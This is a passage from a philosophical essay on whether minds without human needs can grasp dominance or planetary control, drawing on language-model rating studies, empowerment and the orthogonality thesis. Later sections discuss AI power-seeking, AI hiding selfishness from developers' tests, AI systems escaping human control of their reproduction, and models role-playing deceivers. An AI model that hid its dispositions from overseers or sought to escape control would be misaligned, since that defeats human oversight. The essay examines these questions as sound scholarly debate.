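The 2025 version also tested whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agreed with each other. In 16 of the 28 comparisons that didn't involve the senses or movement, there was no good evidence that the model agreed less. The same was true of only 4 of 24 sensory comparisons and 2 of 20 motor comparisons.

One of the first seven scales, called "dominance", measures how much control a word makes the rater feel. Three of the four models agreed with individual raters on this scale better than the raters agreed with one another. This is less impressive than it sounds because individual ratings are noisy, so a model that gives roughly the average answer will often match a person better than another person does. The scale also measures a feeling of control, not a relation of dominance between two individuals. Still,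 if having no feelings about control made a system fail on any of the 18 scales, it would probably be this one.

Training on images seemed to help most on the scales most closely related to vision. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on those scales, and Gemini's advantage over PaLM followed the same pattern more weakly. The models differed in other ways too, so images may not explain all of the improvement.

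The gap on the sensory and motor scales is also easy to narrow. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini further training on human ratings of English words. This raised the correlation between how the model and people arranged words relative to one another across these scales from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the correlation for bodily movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

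The text had probably already given the model much of the relevant structure, and the ratings taught it to use that structure for this task. A defender of the strong claim could say that the model merely learned to fill in a questionnaire. Wu and colleagues provide some support for this objection, since training in a question-and-answer format hardly improved the model's ratings. But memorised answers would not easily explain the transfer from Dutch to English, or from the senses to movement.

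### Listing properties and rating words

The largest gap between people and models appears on a different kind of task. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to say what came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice", using the instructions from two earlier studies of people. They sorted the answers into categories, which in the first experiment were sensory and motor content, inner states and emotion, social content, and verbal association. They then checked whether the words that drew emotional answers from people, for example, also drew them from models. In a third experiment, the models rated nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly each word relates to emotion or to social life.

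| Task | Nouns | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, first experiment | 293 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties, second experiment | 236 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating on given scales | 751 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

When models listed properties, they produced too many verbal associations and too few inner states. Larger models were better at rating, but not at listing properties. Another AI model sorted most of the answers, but the results barely changed when the researchers re-coded three leading models' output by hand.

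A rating question supplies the scale, so the respondent only has to place the word on it. Someone listing properties has to choose what to mention from everything she knows, and her choice depends on her habits and on what she thinks the questioner wants. Asked to list properties of "justice", one person might recall the day a teacher punished her for something her brother did, while a model might offer "fairness" and "law". Both could still agree, if asked, that the word has a lot to do with emotion. The two kinds of score also measure different things, so 0.37 and 0.76 can't be compared directly.

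Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover the human dimensions when a question names them, but don't use them in a human way when answering freely. They also analyzed two small Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into more interpretable features. For most dimensions, they found features that correlated with the human ratings at about 0.6 to 0.8. When they strengthened a feature linked to social content, the model listed more social properties.

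How much this matters depends on what having a concept means. A surgeon and her patient would list different things for "appendix", but both can plan an operation to remove it. If having a concept means being able to recognise instances, draw inferences and make plans, then a low score on the listing task doesn't show that the concept is missing. But neither task tests those abilities directly. The low scores do suggest that feelings such as fear and humiliation may play a smaller part in a model's unprompted thinking about power than in a person's.

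### Grounding that other people have done

The models succeed at rating because people with bodies wrote the text they learned from. These people saw who gave way to whom, feared some people and admired others, and described all this in memoirs, court records and complaints about their managers. The patterns in their words therefore reflect the world they described, and a model that learns those patterns benefits from experiences it never had.

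Floridi and colleagues accept this explanation but deny that the result is understanding. In their view, language models get around the problem of connecting words to the world without solving it, because the people who wrote the text made the connection and those who read the output make it again, which they sum up as "inheritance is not possession". When Piantadosi and Hill point to the relations among a model's internal states, Floridi and colleagues reply that the corresponding relations in people rest on sensory experience and on social practices in which speakers are accountable for what they say.

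How far this argument extends is unclear. Nearly everything a historian knows about the Mongol conquests also comes from text written by other people. Floridi and colleagues would answer that she belongs to a community whose members trace their knowledge back to events, and that she can draw on her own life to interpret the text. But a model's training text traces back to the same events. Floridi and colleagues also deny that robots with cameras and motors have grounding of their own so far, because these robots process digital representations of the world. A sceptic could say much the same about a brain, which gets its information about the world from nerve signals.

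We can leave much of this disagreement open when considering dominance. A system that has inherited the structure of the concept of dominance may be able to tell which of two courtiers is losing the king's favour, and plan around it, whether or not its words have meaning in the sense Floridi and colleagues require. They allow that models can give sound answers on subjects where human writing is plentiful and consistent, and people have written about power for thousands of years.

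### Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

A mind that never encounters human text can't inherit concepts from it, so it would share human concepts only if very different kinds of learners tend to arrive at the same ones independently. Two hypotheses suggest that they do.

The AI researcher John Wentworth hypothesizes that a wide range of minds will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts, which he calls natural abstractions. In a gas, for example, the exact path of each molecule has almost no effect on anything far away, while the temperature and pressure do. Any mind that wants to predict the gas from a distance would do well to track temperature and pressure, whatever its ancestry. Wentworth expects much of the world to be like this. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed, as the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks trained on different data,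 such as images and text, represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, because all the data come from the same reality. They found that better language models resembled vision models more closely, though the resemblance was far from complete.

The evidence from blindness fits both hypotheses, since blind and sighted people arrive at similar colour concepts from different evidence. But they share a language and nearly all their biology. The findings of Chlapanis and colleagues are harder to interpret. Models from different companies agreed with one another much more than they agreed with people, which looks like convergence on something that isn't the human concept. It could equally be a result of similar training, because these models learn from overlapping text by similar methods. And agreement with people rose with model size on the rating task but not on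 the listing task, so a supporter and a critic of convergence could each cite half of the study. (Supporters could add that their hypotheses are about internal representations, which a list of associations may reflect poorly.)

A 2023 paper by Siddharth Suresh and colleagues, discussed in *conceptual coherence for concrete categories*, found that people's concepts of tools, reptiles and amphibians had a coherent structure, while those of language models did not. If a model's concepts look different from one task to the next, it isn't clear which version should count as having converged. The models in that study are now several generations old, but the contrast between listing and rating in 2026 suggests that the problem remains.

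Dominance is a reasonable candidate for a natural abstraction. If one of two animals wins whenever they meet, that single fact summarizes their past encounters and predicts the next one. Jays, cichlids and baboons all use facts like this, and infants apparently do too. However, these are all social animals that compete for food, space or mates, so they show only that quite different brains can arrive at something like the concept under similar pressures.

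### Minds with and without human text

A mind trained on human text doesn't appear to need a body or primate ancestors to acquire the concept of dominance. The strong claim, that concepts depend on a body and an evolutionary past, could still be true of the full human concept, which includes fear and the experience of looking up at a superior. A model may always lack that part. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the ability of people born blind to reason about colour, or with how well systems without bodies match human ratings. It remains unclear how well a model can follow a struggle for rank as it unfolds, or whether it can plan around one, because ratings and word lists don't measure those abilities.

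There is no direct evidence about a mind that has never encountered human text, so any conclusion must be more tentative. What such a mind can learn would depend heavily on its surroundings. For example, a system might steer a cargo ship through a narrow strait among ships run by rival owners. If it can tell the ships apart and meets them repeatedly, it has good reason to learn which ones hold their course and which ones turn aside. It would then have something close to the concept of dominance, without associating power with height or yielding with shame. It might also define the concept differently from humans, putting a ship that wins by bluffing in the same class as one that is too heavy to stop in time.

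A system that regulates the temperature of a chemical tank, and never encounters another agent, has no such reason to form a concept of dominance. It could be very good at finding ways to achieve its goal and still lack the concept, because the concept would not improve any prediction it has to make. It might work out the general idea of agents with conflicting goals if it were intelligent enough and had some reason to consider it. Intelligence may make the concept easy to learn, but a mind also needs either other agents to observe or someone else's account of them.

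## Whether a mind with other needs could understand planetary control

A navigation system that keeps meeting the same ships might develop something like the concept of dominance, but control of a whole planet is a much stranger idea. No creature has ever controlled a planet, and the people who wanted something close to that had human reasons, such as glory, revenge and fear of their neighbours. A mind with none of these reasons might be unable to understand the goal at all.

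1. An agent can pursue a goal only if it grasps the goal under some description.
2. Any description of planetary control uses notions such as territory, rival and rule.
3. Those notions come from human needs, and a mind without the needs cannot have the notions.
4. So a mind without human needs cannot have planetary control as a goal.

If the argument is sound, it doesn't matter how useful control would be, since an agent can't plan for something it can't think of.

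### What it takes to have a goal

An agent that makes plans almost certainly needs some description of its goal, because it has to compare possible futures with the one it is trying to reach. But one description is enough. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in *Intention* (1957) that a man may know he is sawing a plank without knowing that he is sawing Smith's plank. He cuts Smith's plank whether or not he knows whose it is. Similarly, an agent could aim at something that people would call planetary control while thinking of it in different terms.

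Anscombe also thought that wanting something takes more than being able to describe it. She imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud but can't say what is good about having one. As Gosling explains her view in *Desirability Characterisations*, the question "Why do you want x?" must eventually get an answer that shows x to be desirable. She added, in a passage that Bond quotes in *On Desiring the Desirable*, that the good the agent sees "must really be one of the many forms of good". By this standard, a machine that saw nothing recognisably good in controlling the planet couldn't really want to control it.

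Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, argues that much of the puzzle about wanting a saucer of mud comes from grammar. A man who says "I want a fish" wants to eat one if he is in a restaurant, and to catch one if he is on a river bank with a rod. Listeners work out which he means from what they know about people, but they can't do the same for "I want a saucer of mud". If he says he wants somebody to bring him a saucer of mud and put it in his hands, they know exactly what he wants, which is why they can conclude that he is weird.

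If a conqueror said "I want the planet", listeners would think of palaces, taxes and parades, but if a mind unlike any human's said it, they wouldn't know what to think. If someone then explained that the mind wants the sea to stay at four degrees, whatever anyone does about it, they would understand the goal but not its appeal. Lenman illustrates the difference between understanding what someone wants and understanding why with a passenger who wants the most uncomfortable seat on the plane. We know which seat to give him, but we can't see why he wants it. An alien mind could likewise understand what a would-be emperor wants without understanding why he wants it.

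In 1993, Warren Quinn described a man with an urge to turn radios on. The man doesn't want to listen to them and doesn't care whether they are tuned to a station. Quinn used the case to argue that a bare urge gives a person no reason to act, because it includes no judgement that the action is worthwhile. He may well be right about reasons, but readers can easily understand what the man is trying to do and predict that he would turn on the radios in an electrical shop. The example therefore suggests that an agent can have a goal without seeing any good in it.

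Lenman doubts that a creature whose only desire was to go on eating plankton would ever form the concept of a reason, but such a creature could still find plankton. If Anscombe's standard for wanting in the full human sense is correct, some machines may never want anything in that sense. They could still represent an outcome and plan towards it, which is all the argument from usefulness requires.

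### Lions, bats and untranslatable languages

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Just before this, he described travellers in a strange country who master the language but still can't understand the people. Philosophers disagree about what he meant, but a reasonable reading is that understanding what someone says depends on sharing enough of a way of life. Herdsmen can still tell when a lion is after a goat, so the example suggests that a different way of life limits conversation rather than the ability to recognise what another creature is trying to do.

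Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that people can't know what it is like for a bat to be a bat, because they lack the bat's point of view. If he was right, some facts about experience can be known only by creatures of a similar kind. A machine might then be unable to know what it feels like to give an order and watch a crowd obey. However, a zoologist who will never know what sonar feels like can still work out which moth a bat is chasing and how it plans its turn. By the same reasoning, a machine could understand how someone rules without knowing what ruling feels like.

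The writer Venkatesh Rao draws a much stronger conclusion from Nagel in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. He argues that words such as "intention" and "intelligence", in the sense that makes people fear machines, are meaningful only for an entity with subjective experience. In his view GPT-3, an early language model trained on text from the internet, had no coherent world to experience, so he considers talk of its successors' superhuman intentions philosophical nonsense. But he accepts that a thermostat has a simple kind of intention, because it keeps a room at a set temperature. He doubts that anyone can get from a thermostat to a general intelligence just by increasing some quantity. That is a fair question about engineering, but it doesn't show that a more elaborate goal would require experience.

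A reader's comment below the essay made a similar point. The reader asked whether Rao accepted that robots with bodies could one day make plans, change them when they failed and invent new technology. If so, Rao would have to argue that nobody will build such robots, that they won't want to crush humanity, or that they won't be able to. The reader rejected all three answers. Each answer depends on what the robot can do and what it aims at, and a robot without conscious experience might do just as much as a conscious one.

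Donald Davidson argued, also in 1974, that we can treat a stranger's noises as a language only if we can interpret most of them as sensible remarks about things we also know. If we could translate none of them, we would have no evidence that the stranger was speaking. This counts against the idea of minds completely closed to one another, but it allows for partial failures of understanding. For example, a mind might share our notions of heat and distance but have nothing that corresponds to a parliament.

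Nagel later objected that a failure to translate could lie with the translator. He pointed out that people who never developed beyond the mental age of nine could not understand the theory of relativity, but others could still think about it. Davidson's argument makes it likely that any mind whose goals we can recognise overlaps with ours somewhere, but it doesn't establish whether the overlap would include the idea of controlling a planet.

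### Describing control without politics

The argument is also wrong to assume that a mind can understand only concepts that arise from its own needs. A dung beetle uses a ball of dung as food and as a place to raise its young. People have no use for one, but entomologists understand why the beetle rolls it and why another beetle might try to steal it. They learned this by watching beetles. A machine could learn about territory and rule in the same way, or from human writing.

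A mind that had neither people to watch nor their books to read is a harder case, because it might never form the notions of territory, rival and rule. But those notions belong to a thick description of planetary control, one full of political and social detail. Planetary control also has a thin description, "nothing can now change this outcome". To form it, a mind needs to represent an outcome, consider what could change it, and recognise that none of those things can happen any more. In this description, hostile armies, rust and floods are all just things that could change the outcome.

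A mind with a local goal would think about the planet only because of what it knows about causes. Suppose it wants a pond to stay at a certain temperature. At first, it may worry only about the pump. As it learns more, it may consider the dam upstream, then volcanoes and governments. Its goal still concerns one pond, but its idea of what would make the pond secure now includes most of the Earth.

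The thin description also fits things that nobody controls, such as tomorrow's sunrise. To describe control, it must include the agent's ability to settle the outcome either way, after which nothing can change it. This adds only the concept of the agent's own actions, which anything that plans must already have.

### Three invented minds

A hypothetical mind grows as a crust around a hot spring on the sea floor, on a planet with no other life. It can't move, but it can sense heat and steer the water by opening and closing its pores. It cares only about keeping one chamber warm. It has never had a rival, and "territory" would mean nothing to it because it has never been anywhere else.

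The crust knows that cold currents undo its work. Over the centuries, it has learned that a thick enough wall of minerals keeps the chamber warm whatever the currents do. This is the thin idea of control, applied to a few cubic metres of water. To extend it to the planet, the crust would have to learn some geology. It might infer from tremors that something far away could crack the wall, and wonder whether it could do anything about that, but it would probably never think of the planet as something to own.

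A mind that cares only about proofs, and whose whole world consists of formulas, has no use even for the thin description, because a valid proof stays valid whatever happens. It could be a brilliant mathematician without any notion of control. But if it learns that it runs on computers in a building that needs electricity, it can see that a power cut would prevent it from finishing its next thousand proofs. It can then form the idea of an arrangement that no power cut could disturb. It gains this idea by learning about its circumstances, without acquiring any human needs.

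A third mind runs the sluices of a river delta. Its world model (its internal representation of what exists and how it changes) contains no other agents, so it represents farmers the same way it represents weather. When farmers break open a gate, the mind registers an unexplained drop in the water level. It can aim for a state in which no disturbance ever shifts the level again, and this aim could in principle grow to cover the planet without the mind having any concept of dominance.

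A mind can form the goal of planetary control without the concept of a rival, but it would probably pursue the goal badly, since defeating a rival probably requires that concept. Farmers who have lost their water, for example, come back with better tools and watch for the hours when the gates are slow to respond. Storms don't do this, so a mind that treated the farmers as weather would keep preparing for the wrong thing. A good learner would eventually notice that some disturbances depend on its own last move, which would be a step toward representing agents.

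Living things can also transform a planet without any goal. Cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, release oxygen as waste. Roughly 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the air, which altered ocean chemistry and was probably poisonous to many of the microbes alive at the time. The cyanobacteria had no concept of an atmosphere and didn't control it, since they couldn't have chosen a different one, but they changed the planet more than any emperor has. Even if the unintelligibility argument were sound, it would rule out only the aim of controlling the Earth, and a system without that aim could still change the Earth enormously.

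### Measuring control in bits

There is a mathematical definition of control that mentions neither rivals nor needs. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, observed that sugar is good for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and that all three bring more options. They wanted a single measure of this common advantage. They called it empowerment and defined it as the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its own later sensor readings:

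$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions and $S$ is the agent's sensor reading afterwards. The mutual information $I(A;S)$ is how much someone would learn about the actions, on average, from seeing the reading. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a)$ the agent could use to choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does.

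In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one reading. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that the formula then reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. For example, a robot with three switches, each controlling one lamp, can produce eight patterns of light, so its empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Anyone who sees the lamps learns the answers to three yes-or-no questions about what the robot did.

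A fourth switch that wasn't connected to anything would add nothing to the total. Unreliable equipment reduces the total. If a loose wire left one lamp in the wrong state 11% of the time, that lamp would contribute about half a bit instead of a whole one, and the total would fall to about 2.5 bits.

Researchers first tested the measure in a maze, where an agent can step in four directions or stay put. On an open floor, two moves allow 25 sequences but lead to only 13 different squares, so the agent's empowerment is about 3.7 bits. At the closed end of a straight corridor, two moves can lead to only three squares, which gives about 1.6 bits. An agent that sought empowerment would tend to leave dead ends, even with no rival in the maze and no destination.

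The formula contains no final goal either, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out. (Work on whether AI systems would seek power often uses a different measure, based on how well an agent could do across many possible goals.) Social rank is only a special case, which empowers a chimpanzee because of how chimpanzees live, much as sugar empowers a bacterium. The crust on the sea floor also has some empowerment, since it can make its chamber warmer or colder and feel the difference.

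Other agents can affect an agent's empowerment even if it doesn't represent them as rivals. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* found that dealing with an unpredictable agent lowers empowerment, because it makes the results of one's own actions less certain. An agent that only maximised its empowerment therefore avoided collisions with others, which an observer might call timid. The sluice mind could avoid farmers for the same reason. The basic formula isn't enough for groups in which everyone's options depend on everyone else's choices, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends it to cover them.

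Empowerment depends heavily on the agent's body. If the camera could see only two of the three lamps, the robot's empowerment would be 2 bits, although it would still control all three. Klyubin and colleagues intended this, and give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, this control doesn't count towards his empowerment. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) makes the same point with a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is.

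So an agent can have a high score without controlling much of the world. The robot with three working switches and a good camera already has all the empowerment it can get from setting them once. Owning the rest of the Earth would not raise its score unless it also acquired more switches and better sensors. It might have a reason to acquire them, since Klyubin and colleagues list changes to an agent's own sensors and actuators among the ways to increase empowerment. Whether such changes would ever extend its control to the whole planet depends on what it is able to add.

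Empowerment also differs from the thin description of control. It measures how many options an agent has, and an outcome that nothing can change leaves none. If the robot welded its switches in place so that the lamps stayed on for ever, it would have secured that outcome completely, but its empowerment over the lamps would be zero. A mind that cared only about keeping the lamps on would be content with that. Conversely, Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal state that leaves it with few options. Planetary control combines the two ideas, because the controller can go on settling what happens and nobody can prevent it.

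### Minds with unfamiliar models of the world

Maomei Wang (2025), in *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?*, focuses on what a mind believes about the world rather than what it needs. She discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. People who predict that AGIs will seek power usually assume, often without saying so, that the machines' world models will resemble human ones. Wang argues that without this assumption, it is unclear whether AGIs would seek the kinds of power these predictions stress, or any other familiar kind.

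Wang doesn't find this reassuring, because a mind with a very different world model might discover kinds of power that people have never thought of and so don't guard. For instance, a machine that understood the economy mainly as a pattern of timed messages might ignore land and armies and focus on the clocks that timestamp bank transfers and keep power grids synchronized. She concludes that researchers should try to align AI systems' world models, as well as their values, with human ones.

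Her opponents could reply that the assumption is reasonable for the AI systems people build. Language models, for example, have picked up much of the structure of human concepts from human writing. Her opponents could also argue that a mind that has to act among people will make bad predictions until it represents them as agents. These replies are fairly persuasive for systems trained on human text, but they hardly apply to a mind that learned from something else entirely and seldom had to deal with people.

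Wang's doubt is about familiar kinds of power. It would be much harder to argue that a capable mind might find no kind of power useful. If its world model contains actions, and outcomes that depend on them, then some situations give it more influence over those outcomes than others. The only exception seems to be something like the mathematician whose world consists of formulas. This supports the more worrying half of Wang's argument, that people may not recognise such a mind's influence, because what counts as influence depends on which actions and outcomes its model contains.

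### Humans in the service of ants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines the reverse situation, in which humans are the more capable minds. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve their interests, and he writes short memoirs by these humans. In one, the humans get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them beside the colonies to have more to kill. The ants could never have foreseen this, and nobody could explain to them what an anteater farm is.

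The humans in the memoirs have no need for an ant hill, but they understand what the ants are trying to do with one. The ants fail to understand the humans mainly because they lack the mental capacity to grasp farming or infectious disease. They would lack it even if they had human needs. If machines ever exceeded people in mental capacity by a similar margin, they would probably understand human ambitions more easily than people would understand the machines' ambitions. Conitzer admits that the analogy is strained, since ants and humans both evolved and AI did not, and an imagined case can't show what real machines would be like.

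Conitzer also finds a limit to how well the humans can understand the ants. In a later memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they could comprehend spaceships that travel close to the speed of light. Its members disagree, and he suspects the question may have no answer, because ants that could comprehend such things would no longer be ants. Similarly, a machine could know exactly what people mean by ruling the world and still be unable to tell what they would think of an option they have no concept of.

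In another memoir, the humans have taken over Mars and many other planets and are starting to intervene against meteorites and volcanoes, all to keep the ants safe. The ants don't know what a planet is and want nothing bigger than an ant hill protected. The humans took over planets only because they know how many things could destroy an ant hill.

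## Whether intelligence brings a desire to dominate

A mind may understand what controlling a planet would mean without wanting to do it. A pacifist historian of the Mongol conquests is a human example, but a single case can't show whether intelligence makes a desire to dominate more *likely*. Desire here means a final goal of dominating or a drive to do so, not a wish for power as a means to something else.

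### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, claimed that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine far more intelligent than any human could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

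He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold complicated goals. A mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid probably wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

The weak reading of the thesis is that such combinations are possible, and the strong reading is that they are also about equally easy to make. Bostrom defended only the weak reading. He noted that even someone who knew how to build a superintelligent machine might find it hard to give it a chosen goal. He also thought that a simple goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to build in than human values, which contradicts the strong reading.

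A simple example supports the weak reading. Suppose a program plans delivery rounds by predicting where each route leads and picking the one with the best score. If someone changes the scoring rule from "fewest kilometres" to "most left turns", the program plans just as well as before, even though its new goal is pointless. Modern AI systems don't separate so neatly into a planner and a score. They acquire abilities and tendencies in the same training, so some combinations may turn up far more often than others. For this reason, the strong reading is probably false, and some possible minds may be unlikely to be built.

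One objection to even the weak reading is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is worth wanting, and would then want it. Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate would answer this objection, but Bostrom didn't want to rely on it. He pointed out that an agent might have desires strong enough to override its beliefs about what is good, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. Someone might also build a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

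Bostrom also discussed a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be superb at predicting and planning, which is all that intelligence requires in Bostrom's sense.

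The man already knows that pain hurts just as much on Tuesdays, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone. This knowledge would change his plans only if he came to care about the pain in advance. A critic might say that someone so clever would come to care if he reflected enough, but a defender of the thesis sees no reason why he must.

Bostrom gave a similar answer about morality. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, he argued, a machine could be an excellent planner and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. Someone who believes in such facts could still hope that this faculty usually comes with general intelligence. The weak reading is compatible with that hope but doesn't support it.

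### Neither kindness nor ambition

People who worry about AI often use the orthogonality thesis against the hope that a very intelligent machine would be wise and therefore kind, but it counts equally against the expectation that the machine would be domineering. Boudry (2025) uses it in the second way in *The Selfish Machine*, where he writes that two equally smart entities can have totally different aims, or none at all. In his essay for Human Progress, he imagines an intelligence that understands things without striving for anything.

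But the thesis also allows for a brilliant mind that wants to dominate everyone for the pleasure of it, like the alpha male in Pinker's complaint. Sceptics who expect real machines to be different need a further argument about where machines get their goals, and they usually appeal to evolution.

1. People have a drive to dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors who competed successfully.
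2. AI systems have not gone through selection of that kind.
3. Nothing else would give them the drive.
4. So AI systems will lack it.

Sceptics often leave out premise 3, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. For example, natural selection gave birds the ability to fly, but it isn't the only way to produce that ability, since people build aeroplanes.

Premise 1 is fairly uncontroversial. Bostrom would expect an intelligent alien to care about things like food, injury and offspring, and perhaps reputation, because it would have evolved. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich think that evolved aliens might well share the human desire for dominance. But selection doesn't always favour such a desire. Honeybees evolved a sting that kills the bee using it, and knotweed evolved to spread without contests for rank. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in the circumstances,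 which for our ancestors often included winning such contests.

### Selection by markets and developers

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, rejected premise 2 in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems arguably meet all three, since companies make many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that do badly in the market. Because natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, Hendrycks expected competition among companies and armies to produce selfish AI.

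This claim is less about desire than the word "selfish" suggests. An online textbook, AI Safety Book, defines selfishness in this context as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, gives the example of an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder for humans to interpret, and counts this as selfish because it reduces human control. An AI could do this without wanting to reduce human control. Boudry and Friederich point out that one could likewise describe a cocker spaniel's genes as using floppy ears to manipulate breeders, though we can explain why people like spaniels without attributing intentions to genes. Selection could therefore shift more and more human decisions to AI systems even if none of them had a drive to dominate.

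Boudry and Friederich's main reply is that Hendrycks conflates blind selection with breeding. Spaniels and wolves both meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they have mostly preferred meek and obedient ones. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated too, since companies decide which ones to develop and release. AI developers also copy ideas from rivals and redesign systems in large leaps, so AI development depends less than ordinary evolution on gradual selection among small variations.

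Domesticated doesn't mean safe, as Boudry and Friederich are careful to add. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might want lethal machines.

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that a developer who breeds selfishness out of an AI may make it less competitive, and that somebody else may then build a more selfish and more successful one. He also argued that anyone who considers natural selection negligible has to show that it won't occur or that it will be weak. To show that it will be weak, they would have to establish that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there will be few different ones, and that there will be little competition.

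Boudry answers that competition can make products safer. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Rival states also have a reason to be cautious, because no government wants a weapon that might turn on it.

These examples work best for faults that customers can see and dislike. Passengers notice a crash and know which airline to blame. But if a forecasting system gradually makes a firm's managers dependent on it, they may be delighted with the forecasts and renew the contract every year. Darwin wrote, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that human breeders can act only on "external and visible characters". AI developers can examine more than a dog breeder can, but they too cannot act on traits that their tests miss.

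A system that understood the tests might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would already have to be selfish to want to hide it, so the hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be the cause, many generations of AI would each have to become slightly more selfish without developers noticing and correcting the trend. This is a good reply to the claim that deception creates selfishness, but it is less reassuring about imperfect tests, because a test that removes only the obvious cases leaves the subtle ones to multiply even if no system hides anything.

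### Escape from the breeders

In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished two scenarios in *Evolvable AI*: "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports their warning that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will favour traits that help the systems escape. Similarly, a course of antibiotics that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

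Boudry accepted the distinction in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) but argued that an ecosystem scenario is further away than the three researchers suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That may well be the right policy, but it is not evidence of how likely AI systems are to acquire a drive to dominate.

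Both sides agree that AI systems evolving without human control would be very dangerous, but whether such systems came to seek dominance would depend partly on how they competed. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined a walled "Robotic Park" where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to make more of themselves. Something like a lust for dominance could easily develop there. Programs that spread by hiding on neglected servers would instead become better at hiding. They might be hard to get rid of, yet not try to rule anyone.

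Boudry and Friederich also point out that selection might not stay blind after an escape. AI systems that understood themselves well enough could plan their own successors, whose traits would then depend on what those systems wanted.

### Learning the drive from people or from contests

A system can also acquire human tendencies from humans themselves, which casts doubt on premise 3. The clearest case is a hypothetical one that Bostrom discusses, a computer simulation of an individual human brain detailed enough to reproduce the person's mind. The simulation might keep some of that person's motives even after engineers made it far more intelligent, although Bostrom warns that the process could also corrupt them. It could therefore have a person's ambitions without ever having competed for food or mates, as the person's ancestors did.

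Language models inherit much less. They learn from human writing, including the plots of usurpers and the memoirs of generals. To predict how a usurper's speech continues, a model has to represent what such a person would want, and it can then produce similar speech. Boudry regards this as role-play that depends on context, not on a stable disposition. He still considers it a concern, because a model that slips into the role of a liar can deceive people whether or not it has a liar's motives.

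A power-seeking role that a model plays usually ends with the scene, whereas a drive for power would carry over into new situations. Human writing also includes loyal deputies, contented gardeners and people who turned down high office, so imitation alone gives no particular reason to expect a model to act like a usurper rather than a gardener. Developers then train models further to favour some kinds of behaviour over others.

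Training in competitive settings might create a drive to dominate more directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of games against itself, and was trained only to succeed in those games. It became extremely good at beating opponents but showed no sign of pursuing anything beyond the game, so training on contests isn't enough to produce a general desire to dominate. However, AlphaZero's environment contained only the game, so it had no opportunity to develop wider tendencies.

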